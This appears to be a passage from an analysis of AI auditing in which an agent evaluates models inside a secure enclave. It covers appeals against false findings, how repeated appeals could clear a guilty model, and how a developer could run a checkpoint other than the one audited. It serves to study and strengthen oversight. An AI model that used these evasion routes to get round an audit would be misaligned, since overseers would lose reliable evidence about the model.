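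An appeals process could correct some false accusations. The developer would submit further evidence or propose another experiment, and the agent would evaluate it inside the enclave. But a guilty developer could appeal repeatedly. If each appeal has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly clearing the model, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one of ten appeals will succeed. A public record of every rejected appeal would at least reveal the repeated attempts. Appeals would not correct a false all-clear, because the developer has no reason to challenge it and the auditor has seen no evidence against it.

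The agent can also inspect only what somebody connects to the enclave. Its report that one checkpoint passed can be accurate even if the company uses a different checkpoint internally. An evaluator with access to the developer's premises could choose the questions, confirm that the enclave receives the right checkpoints and logs, and return regularly to check that nobody has disconnected them.
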